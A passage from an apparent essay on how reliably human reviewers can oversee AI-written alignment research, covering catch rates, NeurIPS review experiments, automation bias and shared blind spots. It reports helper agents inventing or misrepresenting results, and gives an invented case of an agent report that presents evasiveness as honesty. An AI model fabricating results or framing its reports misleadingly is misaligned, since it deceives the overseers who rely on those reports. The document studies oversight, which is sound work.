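The clean review lowers the risk of a serious error only from 30% to 23%. A clean review from someone who catches 90% of serious errors would lower it to about 4%.

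Adding reviewers helps, but less than their average catch rate would suggest, because some errors are harder to find than others. If every error were equally hard to find, six independent reviewers with a 30% catch rate would together find 88% of them. But suppose a paper has three easy errors, which each reviewer has a 60% chance of finding, and six hard ones, which each reviewer has a 15% chance of finding. The average catch rate is still 30%, but the six reviewers would find only 75% of the errors, and nearly all of those they missed would be hard ones.

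### Two committees, one paper

NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that Leike used as evidence for human judgement, has twice given the same papers to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the 2014 experiment as programme chairs and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The committees disagreed about 43 of the 166 papers. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other accepted 44, with 22 in common.

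The conference repeated the experiment in 2021, when it had more than five times as many submissions as in 2014. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers (23.0%), which fits the 77% agreement Leike cited. The paper found no clear change in consistency since 2014.

The committees agreed even less about which papers were outstanding. One recommended 29 papers for talks or special mention and the other recommended 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Some of the disagreement was mild. The organisers had asked committees to mark borderline decisions, and when Beygelzimer and colleagues counted a borderline accept as agreeing with a reject, and a borderline reject as agreeing with an accept, the disagreement rate fell to 16.0%. But on 24 papers, both committees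 were unanimous and reached opposite decisions.

Cortes and Lawrence traced much of the inconsistency in 2014 to the reviewers' own opinions. They modelled each score as the sum of three parts:

$$y = f + b + \epsilon$$

Here $f$ is the quality that all reviewers see in the paper, $b$ is how generous the reviewer is in general, and $\epsilon$ is that reviewer's particular opinion of that paper. The estimated variances were 1.28 for $f$, 0.24 for $b$ and 1.27 for $\epsilon$. So after correcting for generous and harsh reviewers, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers didn't share.

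Seven years later, they also checked how often the papers had been cited. Among accepted papers, reviewers' scores had no significant correlation with citations. Among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to have more citations. They concluded that the 2014 process was good at identifying poor papers but poor at identifying good ones. Citations measure influence, not correctness, so this result doesn't show how many of the accepted papers were wrong.

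### Why agreement is not correctness

If there is a right decision on a paper, at least one of two committees that disagree about it must be wrong. The 23% disagreement in 2021 therefore implies that the committees were wrong about at least 11.5% of the papers on average. The disagreement rate sets no upper limit on errors, because both committees could follow the same bad rule, such as choosing papers by the number of references. Cortes and Lawrence, who give that example, add that if mistakes are inevitable, some variation may be useful because it can stop the process from rejecting the same kind of paper every time.

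The 2021 experiment also provides a little evidence about serious errors. The conference found what it considered a fatal flaw in four papers that one committee had accepted, and rejected them. The committee had singled out one of these papers for special mention. In two other cases, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal, and the conference eventually accepted both papers. Flaws like these explain only a few of the 203 disagreements, so most were probably about how novel or important the work was. Nobody knows how many fatal flaws both committees missed.

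Two separate reviews can give a rough estimate of how many errors both missed, if the reviewers list specific errors. Suppose Ann finds 10 errors in a codebase, Ben finds eight, and four are on both lists. Ben found four of Ann's 10, so his catch rate seems to be about 40%. If his eight errors are 40% of the total, there are about 20 errors. Ann and Ben have found 14 of them, so they have missed about six. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping.

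The method assumes that all errors are equally easy to find. If two reviewers find the same eight obvious errors and nothing else, it estimates that none remain, even if both missed a dozen hard ones. The estimate seems more certain the more the reviewers agree, but it may be badly wrong.

### Two AI-written papers and their expert reviewers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the main research questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The original authors, who knew the subject unusually well, then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

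The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both papers. One scored 2 out of 6 ("Reject") and the other 1 ("Strong Reject"), and the reviewers were confident or certain of their verdicts.

The first question came from researchers at the AI Security Institute and was close to alignment research. They asked whether people can control a model's personality by making structured changes to its weights. This might help prevent behaviour such as cheating during training. The agent trained models to be formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious or technical. David Africa, one of the original authors, objected that the agent had apparently hand-picked these traits, and that its results didn't hold when it expanded the list to ten.

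Africa also criticised how the agent measured success. It trained a model on text typical of a trait, then mainly counted how many of the model's words appeared on a list of words typical of that trait. A model could therefore score as more cheerful just by repeating cheerful words. He also wanted a comparison with a model trained on ordinary instructions, to separate the effects of the trait from those of any further training.

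The other question concerned models that make predictions from tables of data, such as medical records. The agent had to design an alarm that would go off when new data made such a model less accurate. It tested several signals from inside the model, found that none worked well, and concluded that no such signal would help. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". The agent then recommended an alarm based only on the model's predictions, which scored 0.76 on artificial changes in the data but 0.60 on real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance.

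Nguyen found problems that would be easy to miss on a quick reading. The main text and the appendix described the recommended alarm differently, so it wasn't clear which version had produced the results. The agent had also written its own version of a rival method even though the original code was publicly available, and errors in that version might have made the method look worse than it was.

### How much the reviewers' own research mattered

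General scientific training was enough to make some of these criticisms, such as that a few failed attempts don't prove something impossible, or that word counts are a doubtful test for a model trained on the same kind of words. The agents' own AI reviewers, which had no access to the original research, raised many of the same objections. But they mixed the serious problems with minor ones and usually recommended only a "Weak Reject".

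Specialist knowledge mattered more for other points. Nguyen recognised that the recommended alarm closely resembled earlier methods. He also knew from his own work that the internal signals the agent had tried didn't work, so he could confirm the agent's narrow finding but reject its general conclusion. A reviewer without that experience might have had to rerun the experiments.

Having done the same research could also bias a reviewer. Africa and Nguyen knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. In a side comment he said he wouldn't put in a formal review, Africa complained that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". Both men also co-authored the study by Kirgis and colleagues, whose core team includes people known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. The study discloses all this and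 publishes the reviews. The verdicts were probably still right, since neither paper met the conference's page limit.

Kirgis and colleagues say this kind of grading takes experts days, which is why they studied only two papers. They don't report the exact time.

Kirgis and the rest of the team also spent more than a hundred hours on the agents' logs, according to their essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They found five cases in which a helper agent had invented or misrepresented a result. The main agent had caught all five before the final draft, so a reviewer who read only the paper would not have known about them.

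The study doesn't provide a catch rate. Nobody had a complete list of the errors in either paper, so we can't tell how many the reviewers missed. Both papers were also clearly poor, and an expert who can reject a bad AI paper might still accept one that looks good but contains a serious mistake.

### When AI papers pass review

Some AI-written papers have passed ordinary peer review. Kirgis and colleagues report that one of three papers from the automated system AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a 2025 conference workshop. The developers then withdrew it, as they had agreed to. The company Intology reported that a major language-technology conference had accepted a paper by its system Zochi, though people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

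An acceptance is weak evidence when a developer can submit many papers and announce only the successes. When two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same paper in 2021 and one rejected it, the other accepted it 14.9% of the time. If five AI-written papers each had that chance, the probability of at least one acceptance would be about 55% (1 − 0.851⁵). Seriously flawed papers would do worse, because many of the rejected papers were respectable work, but a developer could submit more than five.

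Ahmed and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems research problems from published studies in the natural sciences. Experts who had not written those studies compared the AI systems' results with the published ones, so no one had to judge a rival answer to their own question. However, the published answers may already have been in the models' training data, a problem Kirgis and colleagues avoided by using unpublished work.

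### How far the evidence carries over

Reviewers of alignment research may well do better than the *BMJ*'s volunteers, because a lab could pay them, give them several days instead of two hours, and let them run the code. The medical reviewers had only a manuscript, and even careful reading can't reveal a bug that doesn't appear in the manuscript. NeurIPS reviewers work under similar limits, and the conference doesn't expect them to verify every line.

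Medical reviewers also have the advantage that clinical trials follow well-established rules about randomisation, comparison groups and statistics, so they know roughly what to look for. Alignment researchers have no comparable rules for deciding whether an honesty test measures honesty. Schroter and colleagues warn that reviewers are particularly likely to miss major errors about a study's context. If that is also true in alignment research, reviewers may be better at finding faults in an experiment than at noticing that it doesn't answer the question that matters.

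A journal can also plant only errors it already recognizes, so it can't plant a mistake that the whole field would make. If Bowkis and colleagues are right that training removes the errors people notice, the mistakes left in AI-produced research could be harder to find than planted ones. The medical catch rates might then overstate how many of these mistakes reviewers would catch, even with more time.

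The NeurIPS results carry over more directly in some ways, because many alignment papers use the same methods and appear at the same conferences. But much of the committees' disagreement was probably about novelty and importance, and someone checking a safety result doesn't need to decide whether it deserves a conference talk. Disagreement about whether a test is relevant to safety does matter a great deal, and better code checks won't settle it.

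### Testing the reviewers

A lab could measure how good its reviewers are by testing them on research with known errors. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two sources of material for such tests.

A lab can test reviewers on work that an expert can judge easily but a non-expert can't. For example, it might choose 40 analyses of model behaviour, half of them with a serious mistake that specialists agree on, and give them to capable programmers from another field. Some would work alone, while others would have an AI assistant or a structured set of questions. The lab could then compare their answers with the specialists' to see which kind of help let the non-experts find more mistakes. It should also count how often they reported a mistake that wasn't there, because a reviewer who objects to everything would have a perfect catch rate.

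The non-experts stand in for human experts who may one day have to judge work beyond their ability. The comparison is imperfect because a novice who disagrees with a specialist can often learn why, but nobody would be there to correct the experts. A method that brings novices up to the specialists' level also might not help on questions where the specialists are wrong.

The other source is research that people finished after the model's training data ended. Experimenters know how the work turned out, but the result wasn't in the training data. They could ask agents to tackle the same problem, then have reviewers who haven't seen the result judge the agents' conclusions. Bowkis and colleagues propose a version in which non-experts solve such problems with help from agents, while the experimenters vary how the team works and reviews its results.

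Tests like this could include fuzzy judgements, such as whether a promising result would hold up in a larger experiment. But each new model is trained on more recent data, so the tests would keep needing suitable new problems. Recent findings may also turn out to be wrong, and a reviewer who judged them correctly would then lose marks.

Bowkis and colleagues also propose an experiment similar to the *BMJ* ones. One team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team would try to find them with AI help. The teams would record which kinds of error survived each type of review. A basic version needn't be expensive. To measure a catch rate of around 30% to within 10 percentage points, a lab would need roughly 80 reviews of papers with one known serious error each. At eight hours per review and $150 an hour, this would cost about $96,000.

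## Whether the AI's own account steers the reviewer

A reviewer usually reads the author's report of an experiment before opening the code, so they start with the author's view of what question the experiment answers, which number matters and what the result means. When an AI agent writes the report, the reviewer can make two different errors. One is automation bias, which means accepting the agent's answer too readily. The other is anchoring on the agent's framing, where the reviewer checks every step but accepts the agent's choice of question, measure, comparison and explanation, and never asks what the report left out.

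### A deception score that fell

Suppose an agent trains a model to be less deceptive and tests it on 200 questions. The model knows the answer to each one, but something in the prompt puts pressure on it to lie, such as a manager who wants to hear that sales are up. The agent reports that false answers fell from 30% to 6%, and concludes that the training made the model more honest. These are the full (invented) results:

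| Response | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | 140 | 88 |
| False answer | 60 | 12 |
| No clear answer | 0 | 100 |

A reviewer with automation bias might accept the reported 6% rate of false answers without rerunning the scoring program, and so miss any bug in it. A more careful reviewer would rerun the program, get 6% again and approve the report. But they could still miss that the model had stopped answering half of the questions, and that true answers had fallen from 70% to 44% of all questions. Among the questions the model did answer, false answers fell from 30% to 12%. That is an improvement, but the model may just have stopped answering the questions it used to answer falsely.

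It isn't clear whether an evasive model is more honest. Declining to answer is sometimes right, but a customer who asks whether a product is safe may be no better off with an evasive reply than with a lie. The report gives the reviewer no reason to think about this, because it defines honesty as the absence of false answers. It also compares the trained model only with the untrained one, not with a model simply told to be cautious, and it doesn't consider that the model may have learned to recognise the style of the test.

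Bowkis and colleagues expect people to make this kind of judgement in the early stages of automation, including whether agents have improved the underlying property or only the metric. They also count steering a body of research among the hard-to-supervise tasks, because someone has to decide which directions are worth pursuing and whether the work is broad enough. A framing can do more harm across a body of research than in a single paper. For example, a lab that reads 100 reports that all count false answers might never fund a study of evasiveness.

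### How often people follow wrong advice

Much of the experimental evidence on automation bias comes from medicine, where researchers can deliberately give doctors wrong advice and compare their decisions with a known answer. *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (Goddard, 2012), a doctoral thesis that includes a systematic review, pooled four health-care studies of computer advice. People made the error suggested by the wrong advice in 54% of cases when they saw the advice and in 42% when they didn't. After weighting the studies, Goddard estimated that wrong advice increased the risk of a wrong decision by 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%). Many people would have made the same mistake unaided, so counting only the errors made after bad advice would exaggerate the bias.

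Goddard also describes four studies that recorded people's answers before and after they consulted a computer. People switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases. The advice could still help overall. In one study, correct answers rose from 29% to 50%, even though 7% of answers changed from right to wrong. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011; print edition 2012), the journal review that Bowkis and colleagues cite, similarly found that most research shows better performance with computer support, but that people often fail to recognise the new errors it introduces.

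A later experiment with radiologists found a much bigger effect. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

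| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists rated more than half of the images wrongly when the suggestion was wrong. A lab therefore shouldn't assume that senior reviewers won't be swayed. The experiment compared wrong suggestions only with correct ones, so the figures don't show how much worse the radiologists did than they would have done without any suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, also cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, because the suggestions didn't come from a real AI system.

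### Doctors and faulty chatbots

The older systems mostly gave short alerts or ratings, whereas a language model can also give reasons. A randomised trial from 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

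The doctors given error-free advice averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. Using the advice was optional, but NEJM Clinician, a medical digest, reports that about 70% of doctors in both groups used it.

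This trial also compared good advice with bad. Its result is still relevant to research review, because a reviewer nearly always has a report to read and needs to know how much harm an error in it could do. The training evidently didn't fully protect the doctors from bad advice, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied what makes wrong advice convincing. Their 46 participants worked in dermatology and each answered 16 questions unaided. After each answer, they saw a response from a language model called CORA and the sources it cited, judged whether each source supported the response, and gave a final answer.

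The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. In 48 cases, the doctor had started with the right answer and CORA was wrong. The doctor kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where none of the sources seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did.

The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't randomly assign the sources, so wrong answers that seemed well supported may have come up on harder questions. Chanda and colleagues also point out that the doctors weren't deferring blindly, since they resisted wrong advice about as often as they adopted right advice (both about 64%). The finding is still uncomfortable for research reviewers, because checking references is part of their job. The mini-papers in the August study had to cite related work, and an accurate citation can make a doubtful interpretation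 look more solid than it is.

Some studies in Goddard's review found no automation bias. Moberg, who ran one of them in 2001, thought this was mainly because the computer's false alarms didn't resemble the mistakes people made, so people could easily dismiss them. This is some reason to worry less about AI agents making errors unlike human ones, but only if the errors are visible in the report.

### Looking only where the AI points

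*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) is the study closest to technical review, though it tested code. It recorded more than 50 hours of work by 29 professional developers, who reviewed programs with or without an AI-written review to start from. Those given the AI's review thought most of its points were valid, and tended to concentrate on the parts of the code it mentioned instead of searching elsewhere. They found more minor problems than developers who worked without it, but no more serious ones, and they didn't save any time.

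The AI's points in this experiment were mostly right, but they influenced where people looked, and this didn't depend on anyone believing a false statement. An agent's list of limitations could affect a reviewer the same way. If the list mentions a small sample and an unusual learning rate, the reviewer may spend an hour on those and never think about evasive answers.

Radiologists can also be misled when an AI fails to flag a problem. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a study in which the share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was nothing to find. The readers also looked at these images less. Results in aviation vary. Goddard cites one study in which pilots missed 55% of the problems that the automation failed to flag but never followed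 a false instruction, and two others in which following false instructions was the more common error.

### Writing assistants that shift opinions

Missing a tumour that the AI didn't mention is still a factual mistake. Evidence that AI text can change how people think about an open question has to come from experiments on writing.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant affected the opinions in the posts, as judged by 500 other people, and the opinions the writers gave in a survey afterwards.

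*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two further experiments, with 2,582 participants in total, that confirmed the effect with biased autocomplete suggestions. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for people with felony convictions, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants' attitudes moved towards the AI's position, and most participants didn't notice the bias or its influence. Warning them before or after they wrote didn't help.

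The suggestions influenced people more when the assistant offered them during writing than when people read them as ordinary text. This suggests that a reviewer who drafts a review with an AI's help may be more easily steered than one who only reads an AI's report. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It found that people who write with an AI shift from searching their own memory for ideas to evaluating and developing the AI's. A reviewer who did the same would judge the agent's explanations well enough but come up with fewer of their own.

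Asking reviewers about the influence won't reveal much if they don't notice it. At AAAI-26, most committee members told Biswas and colleagues that the AI review hadn't changed their view of the paper. They may have been right, but most participants in the writing experiments would also have said that the AI hadn't changed their views.

The effect is probably smaller on expert reviewers. Participants in the writing experiments gave opinions on social questions without having to check anything, whereas a reviewer can examine code and data and has a professional reason to be critical. But a reviewer who decides whether fewer false answers mean greater honesty is also giving an opinion, and running the code won't settle that question.

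### A trial that found no anchoring

Psychologists originally used "anchoring" for a narrower effect, in which people start from an initial value and adjust it too little. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) looked for this effect in 108 researchers who had recently published in or near computer science. Each reviewed a fake paper whose main result appeared in an animated graph. In the full animation, the proposed method raised a score from 2.21 to 2.63 on a five-point scale. The experimenters deliberately showed the experimental group only a frozen frame, in which the score reached 2.23.

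After these reviewers submitted their scores, the researchers told them that a technical error had frozen the graph, showed them the full animation, and let them revise their scores. If the reviewers had anchored on their first impression, their revised scores should have stayed lower than those of the control group, who saw the animation from the start.

The frozen graph clearly lowered the reviewers' initial scores for the paper's evaluation, but after the correction the two groups' scores were almost the same. A randomly chosen member of the control group was about as likely to have given a lower score than a randomly chosen member of the other group as a higher one. The trial may have been too small to detect slight anchoring, but it showed no sign of a trend in that direction.

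This is an encouraging sign that reviewers will change their minds when shown clear new evidence, but we can infer less from it about the effect of framing. The reviewers anchored, if at all, on their own scores. The researchers also told them exactly what had been wrong, whereas nobody tells the reviewer of an AI agent's report that the agent has measured the wrong thing.

Other evidence on peer reviewers is mixed. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which 47% of reviewers changed their scores after seeing scores from fictitious colleagues. They also cite a randomised trial at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, that found no herding in reviewers' discussions.

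None of these experiments tested people who review alignment research, and none measured whether reading an AI agent's report makes an expert less likely to question the agent's choice of measure. Even for ordinary peer review, *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) lists whether reviewers catch AI errors or "propagate them" as a question for future studies. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that fluent AI writing may well make automation bias worse, but the studies it covers hadn't tested this directly.

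A lab could test how framing affects its own reviewers. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) describes how ICML randomly assigned reviewers to a stricter or a more permissive policy on using language models. For 940 papers, the reviewers included at least one under each policy, so the organisers could compare reviews of the same paper. A lab could similarly give some reviewers an agent's full report and others only the question, the code and the model's responses, then count how many in each group noticed a planted problem such as the evasive answers.

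### Judging before reading the conclusion

An AI's view can sway reviewers even when, as a precaution, they form their own first. Chanda's dermatologists did so and still gave up a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where CORA was wrong. In an experiment from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their own answer in about a third of the trials where the AI's answer differed from theirs, and almost never when it matched.

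Neither study shows whether people would have deferred even more if they had seen the AI's answer first. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues compared both orders. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions in medicine, doctors did better with the AI than with conventional resources, whether it gave the first opinion or the second. This result supports using AI advice but gives little reason to insist on a particular order.

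Committing to a view may help more with framing than with answers, because a reviewer can write down things the report might omit. In the honesty example, they could note before opening the report that an honest model should give more true answers as well as fewer false ones. Somebody would have to give them the question in neutral words, since "Did deception fall?" already contains the agent's framing. This might add half an hour to an eight-hour review. (That figure and the other times given for alignment reviews are rough estimates, not measurements.)

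Reviewers could also predict the results after reading the method but before seeing any scores. A reviewer might write that false answers would fall from 30% to 20% and true answers would rise from 70% to 80%. They would then have to look for both numbers, and would find that true answers had fallen to 44%. Writing the predictions would take perhaps 15 minutes. The medical trials didn't test this. It would work only if the reviewer thought to predict something the report had left out.

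### Starting with the data

A reviewer who reads the model's responses first can form an impression before seeing a summary of them. They might read 20 responses in random order, 10 from before training and 10 from after, without knowing which are which. In the honesty example, half of the later responses give no clear answer, so the chance that a sample of 10 would include none of these is about one in 1,000 (0.5¹⁰). At two minutes per response, this would take 40 minutes. A rare problem would usually go unnoticed in a sample this small.

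Some indirect evidence supports putting information before recommendations. Goddard cites a study suggesting that people were less vulnerable to imperfect automation when displays showed the state of a system than when displays told them what to do, because a direct instruction lets people skip a step in their reasoning. Another study found that wrong advice was more likely to change people's decisions when it was prominent on the screen than when it was less prominent. Moving the agent's conclusion to the end of the file would at least make it less prominent.

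Reviewers could then write down rival explanations. For the fall in false answers, these might include greater honesty, greater evasiveness and recognition of the test. Reviewers can check for evasiveness by counting the true answers, and for recognition of the test by rewriting the questions in a different style. Making the list would take around half an hour, but a check that requires new experiments could take a day. Given what *Reactive Writers* found, reviewers should probably make the list without AI help, then ask an AI for further suggestions.

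It is doubtful that more explanation from the AI helps reviewers catch its mistakes. *AI Consilium* cites a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made doctors less accurate, and adding visual explanations of the AI's reasoning didn't remove the effect. In another study it cites, explanations made doctors more likely to agree with the diagnosis they were shown, even though the explanations contained errors. Goddard found one more encouraging study, in which people relied on a computer more appropriately once they understood how it reached its answers.

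### Warnings, ratings and pauses

Telling people about the bias has worked in some settings. *Check the box!*, a paper on AI in recruitment, describes a flight-simulation study in which participants did better than a control group after researchers explained automation bias to them and encouraged them to verify what the system reported. The warnings in the writing experiments may have failed because there was nothing to verify. Pilots can check a reading against another instrument, but people have no similar check for an opinion on the death penalty or for the meaning of a deception score.

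The same flight study found that crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. If that is also true of research review, a second reviewer who reads the same report may add less protection than a lab expects. Two of the studies Goddard reviewed found that making people accountable for their decisions reduced the bias, while a third found that only people who already felt accountable made fewer errors.

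The clearest measured benefit comes from a 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two doctors diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT's advice, which contained serious errors in three of the cases. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation. Those doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

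A traffic light takes a reviewer only seconds to read. Besides making the doctors stop and think, this one gave them evidence about whether the advice was right, because it averaged the judgements of three language models from different families. The trial doesn't show how much of the benefit came from that evidence. For alignment research, the rating would be least useful on questions that all three models get wrong. For example, the light would be green if all three mistook a drop in false answers for an increase in honesty.

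An interface can also force a pause by asking the reviewer to do something before they approve the work. Chanda's dermatologists had to judge every cited source before giving a final answer, and they still accepted wrong answers that seemed well supported. The study had no comparison group without this step, so the step may still have helped. For a research reviewer, it might be more useful to ask what the report doesn't measure. Answering properly would take about five minutes, though a hurried reviewer could type anything. Goddard found that time pressure and heavy workloads may make people rely more on automated advice, so a compulsory pause could do little good if the lab still expects the same number of reviews.

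Together, the initial judgement, the predictions, the sample of responses, the rival explanations and the pause would add about two hours to an eight-hour review, not counting any new experiments. For the ten winning methods in the August study, that would be 20 hours of work, or $3,000 at $150 an hour. For all 1,601 methods, it would be about 3,200 hours and $480,000. AI help might not offset the extra time. The developers in the code-review experiment saved no time, and *AI Consilium* describes a trial in which doctors who used GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer.

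Reviewers also can't forget a report once they've read it, so a lab that wants a judgement free of the agent's framing has to withhold the report from at least one reviewer at the start and make sure colleagues don't describe it to that reviewer. If that reviewer asks about evasive answers and the others don't, the lab will have some evidence that the report influenced what the others looked for.

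## Whether reviewers from one community miss what the model misses

Even a reviewer who has never seen the model's report may miss what the model missed, because both learned the subject from the same papers. A shared blind spot is a kind of error that all the reviewers in a group, or both the reviewers and the model, tend to miss.

Suppose researchers had only tested sycophancy in conversation, by checking whether a model gives a false answer to please the user. A model doing a week's work for a manager could also be sycophantic by quietly dropping analyses that would disappoint the manager. If nobody had written about this, an AI agent researching sycophancy would find no paper or benchmark on it, and a reviewer who knew the literature well would have no particular reason to ask about it.

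### Where the overlap could come from

Current models have almost certainly been trained on the field's papers and forum posts. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith takes it as the strong default that frontier models are exposed to the alignment debate during pre-training on huge amounts of internet text. Preventing this would require companies to substantially change how they train models.

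The August agents also read the literature as they worked. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review from a run on sycophancy, the share of the gap the agents closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. Removing internet access made no detectable difference. Each result comes from a single run, so the drop could be partly chance, but it suggests that the literature review helped the agents.

Feedback during training is another way a model could come to miss what its reviewers miss. If training on human ratings leaves behind the errors that the raters don't notice, as Bowkis and colleagues argue, it matters who the raters are. Carlsmith lists the shortage of good examples and of experts who can give feedback among the obstacles to automating alignment research. With so few experts, the people who grade a model's research during training could easily be the people who review its work later,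 or their former students. Carlsmith also considers training a model to imitate one excellent researcher, whom he calls Bob. If this worked, it might be a quick way to get good research, but Bob would be a poor reviewer of it because he would probably miss the same errors as the model.

The models also influence the researchers. Carlsmith says he has found frontier models helpful for thinking through conceptual questions, and the 28 researchers in the August study could use AI assistants to search for papers and write up their ideas, though the ideas had to be their own. Someone who regularly asks Claude what could be wrong with an honesty test, and then reviews one that Claude designed, may rely on objections they learned from Claude.

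People with the same education don't necessarily make the same errors. Physicists learn from the same textbooks and still catch each other's mistakes. How much a shared education matters depends on how many errors nobody in the group can detect.

### What a blind spot does to a panel

Suppose that three reviewers each miss 30% of the errors in a paper. If their misses are independent, 2.7% of the errors escape all three (0.3³). Now suppose instead that 20% of the errors are invisible to everyone in the group, and that each reviewer misses 12.5% of the rest. Each reviewer still misses 30% overall (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125), so individually they look exactly as good as before. But the share of errors that escapes all three is:

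$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.125^3 \approx 0.202$$

All these figures are invented. The table shows what happens as the lab adds more reviewers of the same kind.

| Number of reviewers | Errors missed by all, if misses are independent | Errors missed by all, with a 20% blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 21.3% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 20.2% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 20.0% |

After the second reviewer, more reviewers from the same background catch almost nothing new. Suppose the fourth reviewer comes from a different background and catches half of the errors that the others can't see, but only 40% of the rest. This reviewer finds 42% of all errors, compared with 70% for each of the others, so a lab that ranked its reviewers by catch rate would put them last. Yet adding them halves the share of errors that gets through, from about 20% to about 10%. A second reviewer from this different background might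 add very little if they saw the same half.

The lab's own records might not reveal the problem. If a paper has 100 errors, two reviewers from the group would each find 70, with about 61 on both lists, so together they would find 79. Estimating the total from that overlap, as in the example of Ann and Ben, would give only about 80. It would look as if about one error was left, when there are really 21.

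Comparing one of these reviewers with the outsider would give a much better estimate. The outsider would find 42 errors, 28 of them also on the other reviewer's list, which implies a total of 105. So an outsider who finds fewer errors may still be valuable for showing how many the regular reviewers are missing. Real results wouldn't be this neat, but a lab could treat it as a warning sign if an outsider's valid criticisms rarely appear on anyone else's list.

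### When the author has the same blind spot

An agent checks its own work before submitting it, which the example has so far left out, and the errors that remain are the ones it didn't notice. Suppose its first draft contains 100 errors, and 20 of them fall in a blind spot it shares with the reviewers. The agent removes 70 of the other 80, so the submitted paper has 30 errors, including the 20 that the reviewers can't see either. A reviewer who finds 87.5% of the 10 visible errors will find about nine of the 30, or 29%.

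If the agent's blind spot covered a different 20 errors, all of which the reviewers could see, the submitted paper would still have 30 errors. But the agent would have removed all but two or three of the errors the reviewers can't see. The same reviewer would find about 24 of the 30, or 80%.

A lab that tested this reviewer on the unedited mix of errors would have recorded a catch rate of 70% without knowing which case it was in. The reviewer's skill and the number of errors in the paper are the same in each case. The cases differ only in whether the reviewer and the author tend to miss the same kinds of errors.

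### What the August agents took from the field

Chen and colleagues' results provide indirect evidence of how closely agents follow the literature. Nearly all (98%) of the sycophancy methods trained the model on its own answers, an approach that Chen and colleagues note builds on 2023 work by Wei and colleagues. Preference optimisation appeared in 95% of the power-seeking methods, mostly as direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, also in 2023. For jailbreaks, the agents combined ordinary safety training with a 2024 technique from Arditi and colleagues that edits the direction in the model's internal activity linked to refusing requests.

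The human ideas don't seem to have been more novel than the agents'. The AI judge of novelty rated them slightly below the agents' usual winning methods, at 36 against 39 for sycophancy and 41 against 42 for power seeking. The researchers had all published in the area, so you would expect some similarity. Chen and colleagues also gave each of five agents a different human idea to start from, but the greater variety didn't improve the results.

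This is far from showing that the agents and the researchers have the same blind spots. Both may have chosen the same methods because those methods work. The agents switched from supervised fine-tuning (training a model to copy good answers) to preference optimisation for jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty once it gave better scores. Agents and researchers who use the same method can still make different mistakes in applying it, and a colleague who knows the method well may be the best person to notice them.

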